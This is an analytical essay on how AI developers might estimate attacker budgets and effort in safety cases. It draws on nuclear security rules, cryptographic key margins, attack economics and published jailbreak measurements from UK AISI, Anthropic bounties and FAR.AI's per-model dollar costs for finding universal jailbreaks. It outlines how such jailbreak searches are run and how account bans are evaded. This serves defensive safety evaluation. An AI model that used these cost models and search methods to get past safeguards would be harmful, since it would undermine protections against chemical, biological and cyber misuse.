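A much older rule draws a different boundary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), section 50.13 of its regulations, exempts applicants for a plant licence from providing design features or other measures specifically to protect against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear plants at the time, adopted the rule amid concern that Cuba might attack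 plants in Florida. The rule is still in the regulations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats it for a newer type of licence.

Section 50.13 depends on who the attacker is, whereas the design basis threat depends on what the attacker can do. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the two are not equivalent. A plant must defend against any force within the design basis threat, whoever sent it, and a force beyond that threat may have no connection with a foreign enemy. A boundary based on capability is more useful for AI companies, because a company that excluded "states" from its safety argument would also exclude a crude phishing email from a state agency, which it could easily stop.

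Some commenters suspected that the commission had set the limit to hold down owners' costs. The commission replied that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding how much protection is adequate, and that it had based the limit on the weapons and tactics private guards could legally use. An AI company that sets its own limit has an obvious incentive to set it where protection becomes expensive, so it should distinguish what it is unable to do from what it would prefer not to pay for.

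Dividing the work of defence protects the public only if someone else covers what the owners don't. For attacks by aircraft, the commission could point to air marshals, reinforced cockpit doors and military air defence, and in March 2006 it rehearsed such an attack with the military, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It still refused to fix an exact point where owners' duties end, calling this "neither possible nor desirable", and it expects guards to keep resisting a stronger force as well as they can. If an AI company says that certain attackers are the government's responsibility, its safety case should name the agency and describe what the agency will do, because otherwise the argument leaves out the strongest attackers.

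The boundary can also move for reasons unrelated to attackers. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed rules with performance-based ones, in response to a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. The commission estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of them for industry, and said that plants would remain protected against credible threats.

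Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, disputed this in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). According to the group, guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and owners could rely on local police instead of their own armed responders. Lyman has long campaigned for stricter plant security, and the commission describes the same changes as flexibility. If the group has read the proposal correctly, owners would do less to defend their plants against equally capable attackers, and local police would have to make up the difference.

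### A margin beyond any budget

Cryptographers can sometimes manage with only a rough estimate of the attacker's budget. An encryption key of *k* bits has 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who has to try them all, while adding almost no work for the defender.

Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul used this property in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) to work out how long keys need to be. They assumed that a 56-bit key was adequate for commercial use in 1982, that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. Each doubling requires one more bit. Over the 44 years to 2026, that adds about 34 bits, for a total of 90.

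NIST, the US standards agency, goes further. Its 2020 guidance on managing keys set a minimum strength of 112 bits, rising to 128 bits from 2031. A 128-bit key has 38 more bits than the Lenstra and Verheul estimate for 2026, so searching for it takes about 275 billion times as much work.

The cost of a search depends on the price of trying one key. Suppose that a dollar pays for 10<sup>18</sup> attempts on specialised hardware, which is an assumed round figure. The cost of trying every key is then:

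- for 80 bits, 2<sup>80</sup> ÷ 10<sup>18</sup>, or about $1.2 million
- for 128 bits, 2<sup>128</sup> ÷ 10<sup>18</sup>, or about $3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which is roughly three million years of the world's economic output.

On average, an attacker finds the key halfway through the search, which halves both figures. An 80-bit search would then cost about $600,000, which one of RAND's crime syndicates could afford. If the assumed price is wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction, a full 80-bit search could cost between $1,200 and $1.2 billion, and whether the key is safe depends on the attacker. The 128-bit key would still be too expensive for every attacker on RAND's scale, so its safety doesn't depend on whether a state would spend $10 million or $1 billion.

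All of this assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying keys. For some types of encryption, mathematicians know shortcuts, so designers use longer keys. NIST rates a 2,048-bit key for RSA, a widely used system, at only 112 bits of strength, because factoring a large number takes far less work than trying every possible key. The rating accounts only for published shortcuts, so an attacker with a better unpublished one could break the key with less work than the rating implies.

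On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found mathematical flaws in cryptographic systems that internet security relies on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are as old as the systems, so anyone who had calculated a margin for those systems had left out an existing weakness.

The companies did not name the systems or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of the margin is gone. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. In principle, a shortcut can remove a margin of any size. If a shortcut reduced the work of breaking a 128-bit system to 2<sup>80</sup> steps, the assumed price would fall from $3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> to $1.2 million, even if the attacker's budget and the price of computing stayed the same.

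Longer keys help when computing gets cheaper, but a flaw in the mathematics may require a different system. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. These standards depend on different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses do not affect them. Both companies now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now as they had planned.

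New mathematics also brings risks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. It also described a new attack on a version of the widely used cipher AES that has fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard one. Neither result affected a system in use. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms and can discard the weak ones.

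No AI safeguard has a safety margin like a 128-bit key's. A developer can add a second filter, but nobody can calculate in advance how much more work it will cause an attacker. The published prices also depend on known methods even more directly than key lengths do, so one new method could make FAR.AI's estimate for Claude Fable 5 obsolete.

### Choosing a rule for each kind of attack

For misuse through a company's interface, the attacker's means are usually the best starting point, because the people who could do the most harm may not want money. The Common Criteria factors fit reasonably well. Expertise would need two entries, one for jailbreaking and one for the dangerous subject, and account bans would narrow the window of opportunity. The time bands are much too wide, though. Davies reported that the effort to extract biological help from a model rose from ten minutes to seven hours,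 but the attack would have scored 0 points for time both before and after. Common Criteria allows evaluators to adjust its values for different technologies, and AI companies would need bands measured in hours. If the misuse is fraud or extortion, the likely profit can justify a lower budget.

Theft of weights calls for more than one rule because the thieves differ so much. The resale value of the weights is a sensible limit on the budget to assume for a criminal gang, but not for a state. The company therefore has to defend against the state's full means or share the work with its own government. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of arranging this, drawing on nuclear and other regulated industries. It concludes that legally enforced standards have the greatest potential to protect against state attackers, at the highest cost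 to industry. A lighter option, giving companies more access to government security testing and staff vetting, would strengthen their own defences but give nobody else a duty to stop the attackers who got through.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, access is unlimited and much of the useful knowledge is public, so two of the five Common Criteria factors add few or no points. The government can't take over part of the defence, as an air force does for a power plant, because the copies are already on private computers around the world. The value of the target helps set the budget only for attackers who want a profit.

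The cryptographers' approach would suit published weights best, because the developer can't strengthen the safeguards on copies already downloaded. Like an encrypted file that must stay secret for decades, the model would need enough protection at release to withstand every later improvement in attacks. No safeguard offers that much protection, so a developer who wants to publish should assume that capable attackers will remove the safeguards, and base the safety case on how much harm the model could do without them.

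## Why attack and defence cost different amounts

Whichever rule sets the budget, someone has to compare it with the cost of an attack, which depends on what the attacker already owns. Suppose a company estimates that an outsider would have to spend $5 million to steal its model weights. A gang with $1 million could still afford the theft if it had already built most of the necessary tools for a different job.

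### The price of one more attack

Security analysts often price an attack by its most expensive component. RAND gives the example of a $500,000 estimate for buying or developing a way to run code on someone's computer through the Chrome browser. It warns that established groups, especially states, pay much less per attack because they routinely build and maintain such tools and reuse them many times. The relevant figure for their next attack is its marginal cost, meaning what one more attack costs an attacker who already has the tools, staff and access.

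In an example with invented numbers, a toolset costs $5 million to develop, and its owner uses it on 50 targets. Each operation costs another $50,000 in staff time and servers.

| Way of counting | Cost per target |
|---|---|
| The first target bears the whole development cost | $5.05 million |
| All 50 targets share the development cost | $150,000 |
| One more target, with the toolset already in hand | $50,000 |

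A defender who relies on the first figure overestimates the cost of the next attack about a hundredfold.

The lowest figure omits the risk that defenders will discover the tools when they are used and fix the flaws they depend on. If each use carries a 2% chance of exposing the whole toolset, which would cost $5 million to replace, the expected replacement cost is $100,000 per use, and a careful owner would count the next operation as costing $150,000. If better monitoring raised the chance of exposure to 20%, that total would be $1.05 million. An attacker who won't need the tools again can ignore the replacement cost, which is one reason to expect more from an operation that a state considers exceptionally important.

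RAND's budgets leave out the cost of building tools. In the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, each grade's budget is for "the specific operation", in addition to any infrastructure the attacker already has. An attack that would cost a newcomer $15 million may therefore fall within OC4's $10 million limit if a state that already owns the tools can carry it out for $2 million.

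Attackers who can't develop tools can buy them. According to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), exploits for unknown flaws in the iPhone can sell for a million dollars or more, and firms such as Zerodium buy flaws and sell them to governments. Once the maker issues a fix, an exploit works only against people who haven't installed it, but dozens of flaws a year end up in the ready-made kits that criminals use. Attackers can therefore pay a small fraction of the original million dollars to use the same exploit against a company that is slow to update its software.

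A universal jailbreak also costs far more to find than to reuse. FAR.AI estimates that finding one for Claude Fable 5 costs more than $14,000, but anyone who received a copy could use it for almost nothing until Anthropic blocked it.

### Searching for flaws

Attackers and defenders may both spend their time looking for flaws and get very different value from it. The computer scientist Ross Anderson explained why in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. In his example, Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and has 1,000 hours a year for testing. Brian, who has to stop him, has the program's source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours a year.

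If there are a million bugs, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average. Paddy therefore finds about one a year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is about 1%. The paper gives 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance, but those results would require 100 million hours of testing. This error overstates Brian's effectiveness tenfold, so correcting it strengthens Anderson's conclusion. To have a 90% chance of finding one particular bug, Brian would need about 2.3 billion hours of testing, which would take him 230 years.

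Brian, the defender, does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, the attacker, and still loses, because Paddy can use any bug, while Brian has to find the same bug Paddy found.

The result changes if there are fewer bugs. Anderson supposes that only 1% of the bugs affect security, which leaves 10,000. Brian still finds 1% of these each year, but Paddy now needs 100,000 hours to find one, so he would have to recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other groups. If only 100 such bugs existed, Paddy's side would need 10 million hours to find one, as many as Brian's side works in a year. Designers can reduce the number of such bugs by keeping the security-critical part of a system small, although Anderson doubts that software companies would accept the inconvenience. One fix can also remove many bugs at once. If half of them were the same kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate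 that half and double the time Paddy needs.

How quickly a fix reaches users also matters. Ordinary software stays vulnerable until each customer updates it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change a filter for every user at once, so one report of a jailbreak can be enough to stop it working for everyone.

Real flaws may be easier to deplete than Anderson's example suggests. In his textbook, Anderson describes a dispute over whether removing bugs helps at all. Eric Rescorla argued that fixing one bug makes little difference to an attacker's chance of finding another. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter then found that the rate of new vulnerability disclosures in the core of the OpenBSD operating system had fallen over six years, which suggests that its developers were leaving fewer bugs to find. Attackers and defenders will also both tend to find the easiest bugs first, so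 Brian's chance of having found Paddy's bug should be higher than 1%.

### When both sides spend more

Analysts have long tried to express the advantage of attack or defence as a ratio of costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews this literature and reports that scholars appear to lean toward the view that attackers have the advantage in computer security, but have reached no consensus.

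Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, explain why a single ratio of attack to defence spending misleads. A fixed ratio of three to one implies that if $3 million overcomes a $1 million defence, $6 million will overcome a $2 million defence. They give the counterexample of a border wall. Invaders can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so one that covers all of it is much more than twice as effective. They therefore treat an attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' spending, *F*(*A*, *D*), and ask how it changes as both amounts grow.

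They argue that, for software flaws, growth in spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a simplified version of the argument, a program has 100 flaws, both sides independently find the same share *s* of them, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker is then left with 100 × *s* × (1 − *s*) usable flaws on average.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws left to the attacker | Chance that at least one is left |
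|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides search more, the attacker has more usable flaws until each side finds half of them. After that, the number falls because the defender fixes most of what the attacker finds. But when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker still has a 63% chance of having at least one to use, and one may be enough. The defender therefore has to find nearly all of them before the extra spending improves safety much.

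This argument holds only if the number of flaws is limited. A language model accepts an almost unlimited variety of prompts, so researchers have had to test how effort by attackers and defenders affects its security. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a study led by FAR.AI, examined adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then retrain it on the attacks. The study measured the computing power used for this defence and the computing power an attacker then needed.

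In one experiment, models had to recognise spam, and researchers measured how much computing an attacker needed to fool them 2% of the time. They plotted this against the computing used for defence, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the attacker's success rate stays the same when both sides double their computing. The slope was below 1 for every model size studied, so the attacker gained whenever both sides doubled. If the slope were one half, for example, and the defender used 100 times as much computing, the attacker would need only 10 times as much to keep the same success rate.

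Larger models took more compute to attack for a given amount of compute used for defence, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. Their largest models had 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks involved sorting text into categories, so the result may not hold for a leading chatbot. The slope shows how fast attack compute grows relative to defence compute, but not which is larger. In the main experiments, the attacker had to find a new attack for each piece of text, while one round of training helped protect against all of them.

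Later work supports some of the optimism about size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed the spam data to find how much defensive training a model needs before a fixed attack succeeds no more than 10% of the time. Larger models reached this target with less computation relative to their original training. But when developers trained the models against a weaker attack, which only adds random text, no model reached it. Defensive training may therefore give little protection against attacks stronger than those used in the training.

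*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of the Qwen 2.5 model with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Larger versions cost more to attack but were not necessarily harder to jailbreak to the same degree. This may be because each attempt on a larger model takes more computation, even if the attacker needs the same number of attempts. A dollar estimate based on such a model would fall as computing got cheaper, even if the model's safeguards stayed the same.

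### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The earlier figure of 63% for a hundred attackers with a 1% chance each therefore also applies to one attacker who makes 100 such attempts. To keep the total chance of success at 1%, the defender would have to reduce the chance for each attempt to about 0.01%.

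A leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it spreads them over many targets, including other governments and arms manufacturers. If it aimed five at one AI company, and each had an independent 1% chance of stealing the company's weights, the company would have a 4.9% chance of losing them that year, compared with 63% if the state aimed 100 at it.

Operations by the same state aren't independent, because they share tools and staff. In the extreme case, every operation relies on the same exploit, which has a 1% chance of working against the company. All the operations then succeed or fail together, so the chance that any of them succeeds stays at 1% however many the state runs. But attackers learn from failure. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with every attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 43%, compared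 with 10% if the chance never rises. The defender may learn from the same failures, but only if it notices them.

The attacker's costs also include failed attempts. If each attempt costs $150,000 and has a 1% chance of success, the average cost of a success is $15 million. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of computer security, points out in her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts and dead ends, so even a well-documented attack probably cost more than it appears to have. She once asked an organiser of a National Security Agency defence exercise how many attempts a successful breach takes. The organisers hadn't collected the figures, because recording every attempt would have distracted the participants. Anyone using the formula will usually have to rely on judgement to estimate *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

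### Where defence is cheaper

When an attacker has to get past several obstacles in a row, the probabilities of passing each one multiply, which helps the defender. If a dangerous request must pass three filters that fail independently, and each misses 10% of such requests, only 0.1% get through. If the same trick fools all three, 10% get through, and the second and third filters add expense but no protection.

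Long conversations give a monitor many chances to catch the attacker. If the monitor has a 5% chance of detecting the attack in each exchange, and the attacker needs 50 exchanges to get useful help, the attacker has only an 8% chance of finishing undetected. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, made a similar argument in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. After a decade of research in which he mostly thought the problem was unsolvable, he now believes that defence has the advantage when a model would have to give detailed harmful help over many turns. He argues that the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep working towards it for thousands of tokens without any monitor detecting it.

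He is much less hopeful about requests that look the same whether the purpose is good or bad. Writing a rootkit, which hides an intruder's software inside a computer, is similar to writing ordinary operating-system code. A filter strict enough to block rootkits would also block paying customers from writing operating-system code, so the developer can't simply keep adding filters.

Account bans raise an attacker's costs by forcing them to replace each banned account. Gleave says bans are weak for now because resellers make new accounts cheap, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit. In a hypothetical case where a search for a jailbreak led to 200 bans, replacement accounts at $5 each would add $1,000 to the cost, while losing a $500 deposit each time would add $100,000. A deposit requirement that costs the defender little could therefore exclude an attacker with a budget of $30,000.

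Detection matters most in long operations. If a company has a 10% chance of discovering an intruder each month, a year-long operation has a 28% chance of finishing undetected. If the monthly chance of discovery is 25%, that falls to 3%. Few companies should assume they are this good at detecting intrusions by states, which often go unnoticed for years. If half of these intrusions go undetected for two years, the monthly chance of discovery is only about 3%, and a year-long operation has a 71% chance of finishing undetected.

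Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, is the best-known case in which attack probably cost more than defence. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Slayton estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran spent tens of millions defending itself. The attack set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. Slayton attributes most of the attackers' expense to intelligence and skilled labour. They had to know how Iran's engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, which people generally don't record on a computer. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013) quotes an expert's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack.

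Valeriano (2017) objects in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since its target was hardened and isolated from other networks. Slayton replies that a case can be worth studying because it is influential, and she describes her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Her explanation also limits what the case implies for AI companies. A thief who wants model weights has to copy information, which she says is far easier than producing a precise physical effect. The thief may also accept being discovered once the copy is complete, and so could save much of what Stuxnet's designers spent on concealment. Someone who wants a model's help to build a weapon is more like Stuxnet's designers, because success depends on practical knowledge of a physical process.

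Iran's large cost advantage as the defender didn't protect its nuclear programme. Slayton estimates that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year, so the attackers had good reason to spend ten times as much as Iran.

### From a nominal budget to an effective one

An attacker's nominal budget is the cash it can spend on one operation. Its effective budget is what an attacker starting with nothing would have to spend for the same chance of success. For example, suppose a gang has $1 million and already owns the $5 million toolset described earlier.

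1. **Check what the nominal figure covers.** If it covers only the operation itself, as RAND's budgets do, list the attacker's existing tools, staff and access separately. The gang has $1 million in cash and the toolset.
2. **Add what a newcomer would pay for the same resources today.** Count only those that would work against this target, and use the current price for anything already on sale or in free circulation. The gang's effective budget is $6 million. Keep anything that money can't quickly buy, such as a trusted insider, as a separate entry.
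3. **Compare figures of the same kind.** An effective budget belongs with the full cost of an attack, and a nominal budget with its marginal cost. The gang can afford an attack that would cost a newcomer $5.05 million.
4. **Price one more attempt.** Include accounts lost to bans and the expected cost of replacing exposed tools. For the gang this comes to $150,000.
5. **Work out how many attempts the attacker can make.** The gang's cash covers six. Lower the number if the attacker lacks the time or staff, or would move on to an easier target.
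6. **Combine the attempts.** If each has a 5% chance, the total is about 5% if they all succeed or fail together, and 26% if they are independent. Use a higher figure if the attacker can learn from failures.
7. **Allow for detection.** Base the allowance on how quickly the defender has found real or simulated intruders, and leave it out if the chance per attempt already includes it.
8. **Recalculate when either side's position changes.** A leaked exploit may make the attack cheaper overnight, while a fix that reaches every user at once may make part of the attacker's toolset worthless.

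## Measuring how much effort safeguards withstand

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Bev Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before the next breach, instead of by time to failure, the usual measure of a machine's reliability. Time is a poor measure of security because a system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach. Effort includes skill and equipment as well as hours.

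A safety argument should include an estimate of how likely a breach is at each level of effort, because the average effort needed for a breach can hide this. Suppose half of all attackers need one hour to succeed and the other half need 199. The average is 100 hours, but half of the attackers who spend two hours would succeed.

Stuart Schechter suggested in 2002 that a market could put a price on the effort of breaking into a system. His "cost to break" is the price at which somebody will sell a new way in. If a company offers $10,000 for one and nobody claims the money, the price is presumably higher. Once somebody accepts, the company knows the price is no more than it paid. But the company learns nothing from the offer about people who haven't heard of it or would rather sell to someone else.

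Researchers who test AI safeguards have measured effort in expert hours, in dollars and through bounty programmes. These methods can give very different results for the same model.

### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) times its own specialists as they look for universal jailbreaks. The fortyfold rise mentioned earlier comes from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which compares two leading models released six months apart. Specialists tried to get help with biological misuse from both. They broke the first in ten minutes with a weakness that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the second. The two attacks worked about equally well. UK AISI says a novice would probably need far longer than seven hours.

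Two models can't establish a trend, and other comparisons show uneven progress. Davies reported that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. He also reported that a single model took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer who quoted the biological figure for the whole model would overstate its resistance in other subjects thirtyfold. Resistance differs between subjects partly because developers build some filters for only one subject, and because subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block without annoying customers.

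A more capable model is not necessarily harder to jailbreak. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Davies attributes most of the improvement to deliberate investment by companies. The number of hours it takes to jailbreak one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, so testers have to repeat the measurement for each release.

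UK AISI's 2026 results for hacking requests are in the same range as its earlier figure for biology. The Decoder reported that UK AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI describes later testing in its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. UK AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI fixed them, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI had worked to fix all the reported jailbreaks by launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

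These specialists had help that a real attacker would lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they could see immediately how the filters had classified each request. In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI also gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain defences so that testers could examine others separately. An outsider with the same skill would probably need more time, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much more. A company could find out by timing two equally skilled teams, one with inside access and one without.

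OpenAI also measures effort in computing time. It spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 per chip-hour, the search cost more than $700,000. With the safeguards on, the best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a hacking test, compared with 83% when OpenAI turned blocking off. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the 10% fell to zero. Well-informed specialists produced at least as serious a finding in a few hours, so a budget stated only in computing time would badly misjudge what such attackers can do.

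Chip-hours aren't comparable between models either. OpenAI reports about 200,000 chip-hours for one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't mean it searched less thoroughly than it did for GPT-5.6, because the count omits computing by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer tools can test more effectively with the same amount of computing.

### Bounties and large red-teaming programmes

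A bounty programme collects attempts from many people and pays only for results. Anthropic's best-documented programmes tested Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first programme, in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical for ordinary use.

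In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version that refused far fewer harmless requests. The challenge had eight levels and ran for about a week. In that time, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the model and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that was close to universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, which is an upper limit on the price of a universal jailbreak in Schechter's sense.

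The 3,700 hours are harder to interpret because people who failed worked most of them, and the person who found the universal jailbreak can have worked only a small fraction. An attacker who could identify that person in advance would pay only for their time, while one who had to hire jailbreakers at random would also pay for many failures. The useful figure for a safety argument lies somewhere between the successful participant's hours and the total, depending on how well the attacker can recognise talent. Recording each participant's hours would help organisers estimate it.

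*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the filters that uses less compute and refuses fewer harmless requests. Red teamers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. These filters held up better than the ones in the public challenge, but the testers spent less than half as many hours attacking them.

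Anthropic reported thousands of hours of testing for Claude Fable 5, but only as a combined total. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether any team worked as long as a determined attacker would. In the 2025 bounty programme, for example, 183 people spent 3,000 hours in total, an average of about 16 hours each, or two working days.

### The dollar cost of a search

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains how FAR.AI calculated its prices. The researchers randomly combined the toolkit's 67 building blocks into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. The researchers tried the candidates on requests in five subjects, dropped most after a few attempts, and then checked the rest against FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

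They then estimated what an attacker would spend to find one such jailbreak:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate.

The price per attempt is what the company charges for processing the request and producing the answer. The number of candidates the attacker has to try depends on how many work and how different the working ones are. If ten working jailbreaks are variations on one idea, the attacker has fewer independent chances to find a weakness than if all ten were different, so the formula gives a higher cost.

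The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests each one. In FAR.AI's model, the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and discards it unless at least four succeed. The attacker then tests the remaining candidates on more requests, for a total of 103 each. Timm and colleagues chose 103 so that a candidate with a true success rate of 85% would have about an 80% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 75% would have about a 5% chance.

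In an example with invented numbers, each attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker tests every candidate on 8 requests, then tests the one in ten that survive on 95 more, so a candidate takes 8 + (0.1 × 95) = 17.5 attempts on average. If one candidate in 100 is universal, the attacker has to try about 100, or perhaps 150 after correcting for near-duplicates. The total cost is $0.05 × 150 × 17.5, or about $131. Testing every candidate on all 103 requests would cost about $773.

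Timm and colleagues give these results for an attacker who uses the short test first:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
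| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The $58 that FAR.AI publicised for Grok 4.5 is simply what the researchers spent on testing the model divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks their random search found. The figures in the table are higher partly because they allow for near-duplicates and a longer reliability test. They also depend heavily on the attacker's method. Without the short test, the four prices for Grok 4.5 rise to between $719 and $954, and Gemini's price for cyber rises to $6,200. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is more reliable than any single price.

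The $14,200 figure is a lower bound that applies if a universal jailbreak exists among the kinds of attack FAR.AI tested and the attacker searches for it in the same way. If no candidate works, the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI therefore assumed the highest success rate still compatible with its failures at 95% confidence, and calculated the cost from that. Since this is an average cost, a lucky attacker could spend less.

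The bound also depends on how long the researchers searched. If they had tested twice as many candidates and all had failed, the bound would have roughly doubled with no change to the model. This is why Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same figure for biology. The matching figures don't show that their biological safeguards are equally strong.

FAR.AI's counts suggest that an expert would need to try far fewer candidates than a random search would. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 candidates the red teamer designed (77%) were universal in at least one subject, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6%). Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 2%. None of the 500 worked against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

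The researchers also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker repeatedly queries a model and uses its responses to improve the attack. These can be particularly effective against well-defended models, but each search costs much more, so FAR.AI's results can't show whether an adaptive attacker would need more or less than $14,200 to break Claude Fable 5.

Different methods gave very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July 2026, but UK AISI had found them in every round of its own testing. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours of a specialist's time costs $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200. The two results are compatible because UK AISI's specialists had inside information and could adapt their attacks, and OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported before FAR.AI began testing. A safety case that cited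 only FAR.AI's figure would omit the strongest evidence against its own argument.

### How a measurement goes wrong

Testers may be less skilled or less motivated than the attackers they represent. Someone who thought they had a 1% chance of winning Anthropic's $15,000 bounty would expect to earn $150, or about $9 an hour for 16 hours of work. That is unlikely to attract a busy specialist, whereas a person who wants to cause mass harm might work for months without pay. Testers can also be more skilled than the assumed attacker, as UK AISI's specialists surely are compared with a novice. Their hours would then understate the effort the attacker would need.

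The rules of a test may exclude the easiest attack. FAR.AI sent each model a single message, sometimes with prepared follow-ups, and did not let it use tools or work through a long task. The results may miss weaknesses that appear only when a model acts as an agent. The rules also determine what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* (2026) reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are easier to settle if the developer publishes its definition of a jailbreak before testing begins.

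Measurements of attacker effort often leave out preparation. UK AISI's seven hours do not include the years its specialists spent learning to attack models. The private red teams that OpenAI hires have worked on several of its launches and developed their own techniques. FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has its toolkit, so its prices leave out the cost of building one. These figures are closer to the extra effort an established attacker would need than to the full effort a newcomer would need. A safety case about novices could reasonably add the effort of preparation, unless somebody has published the tools.

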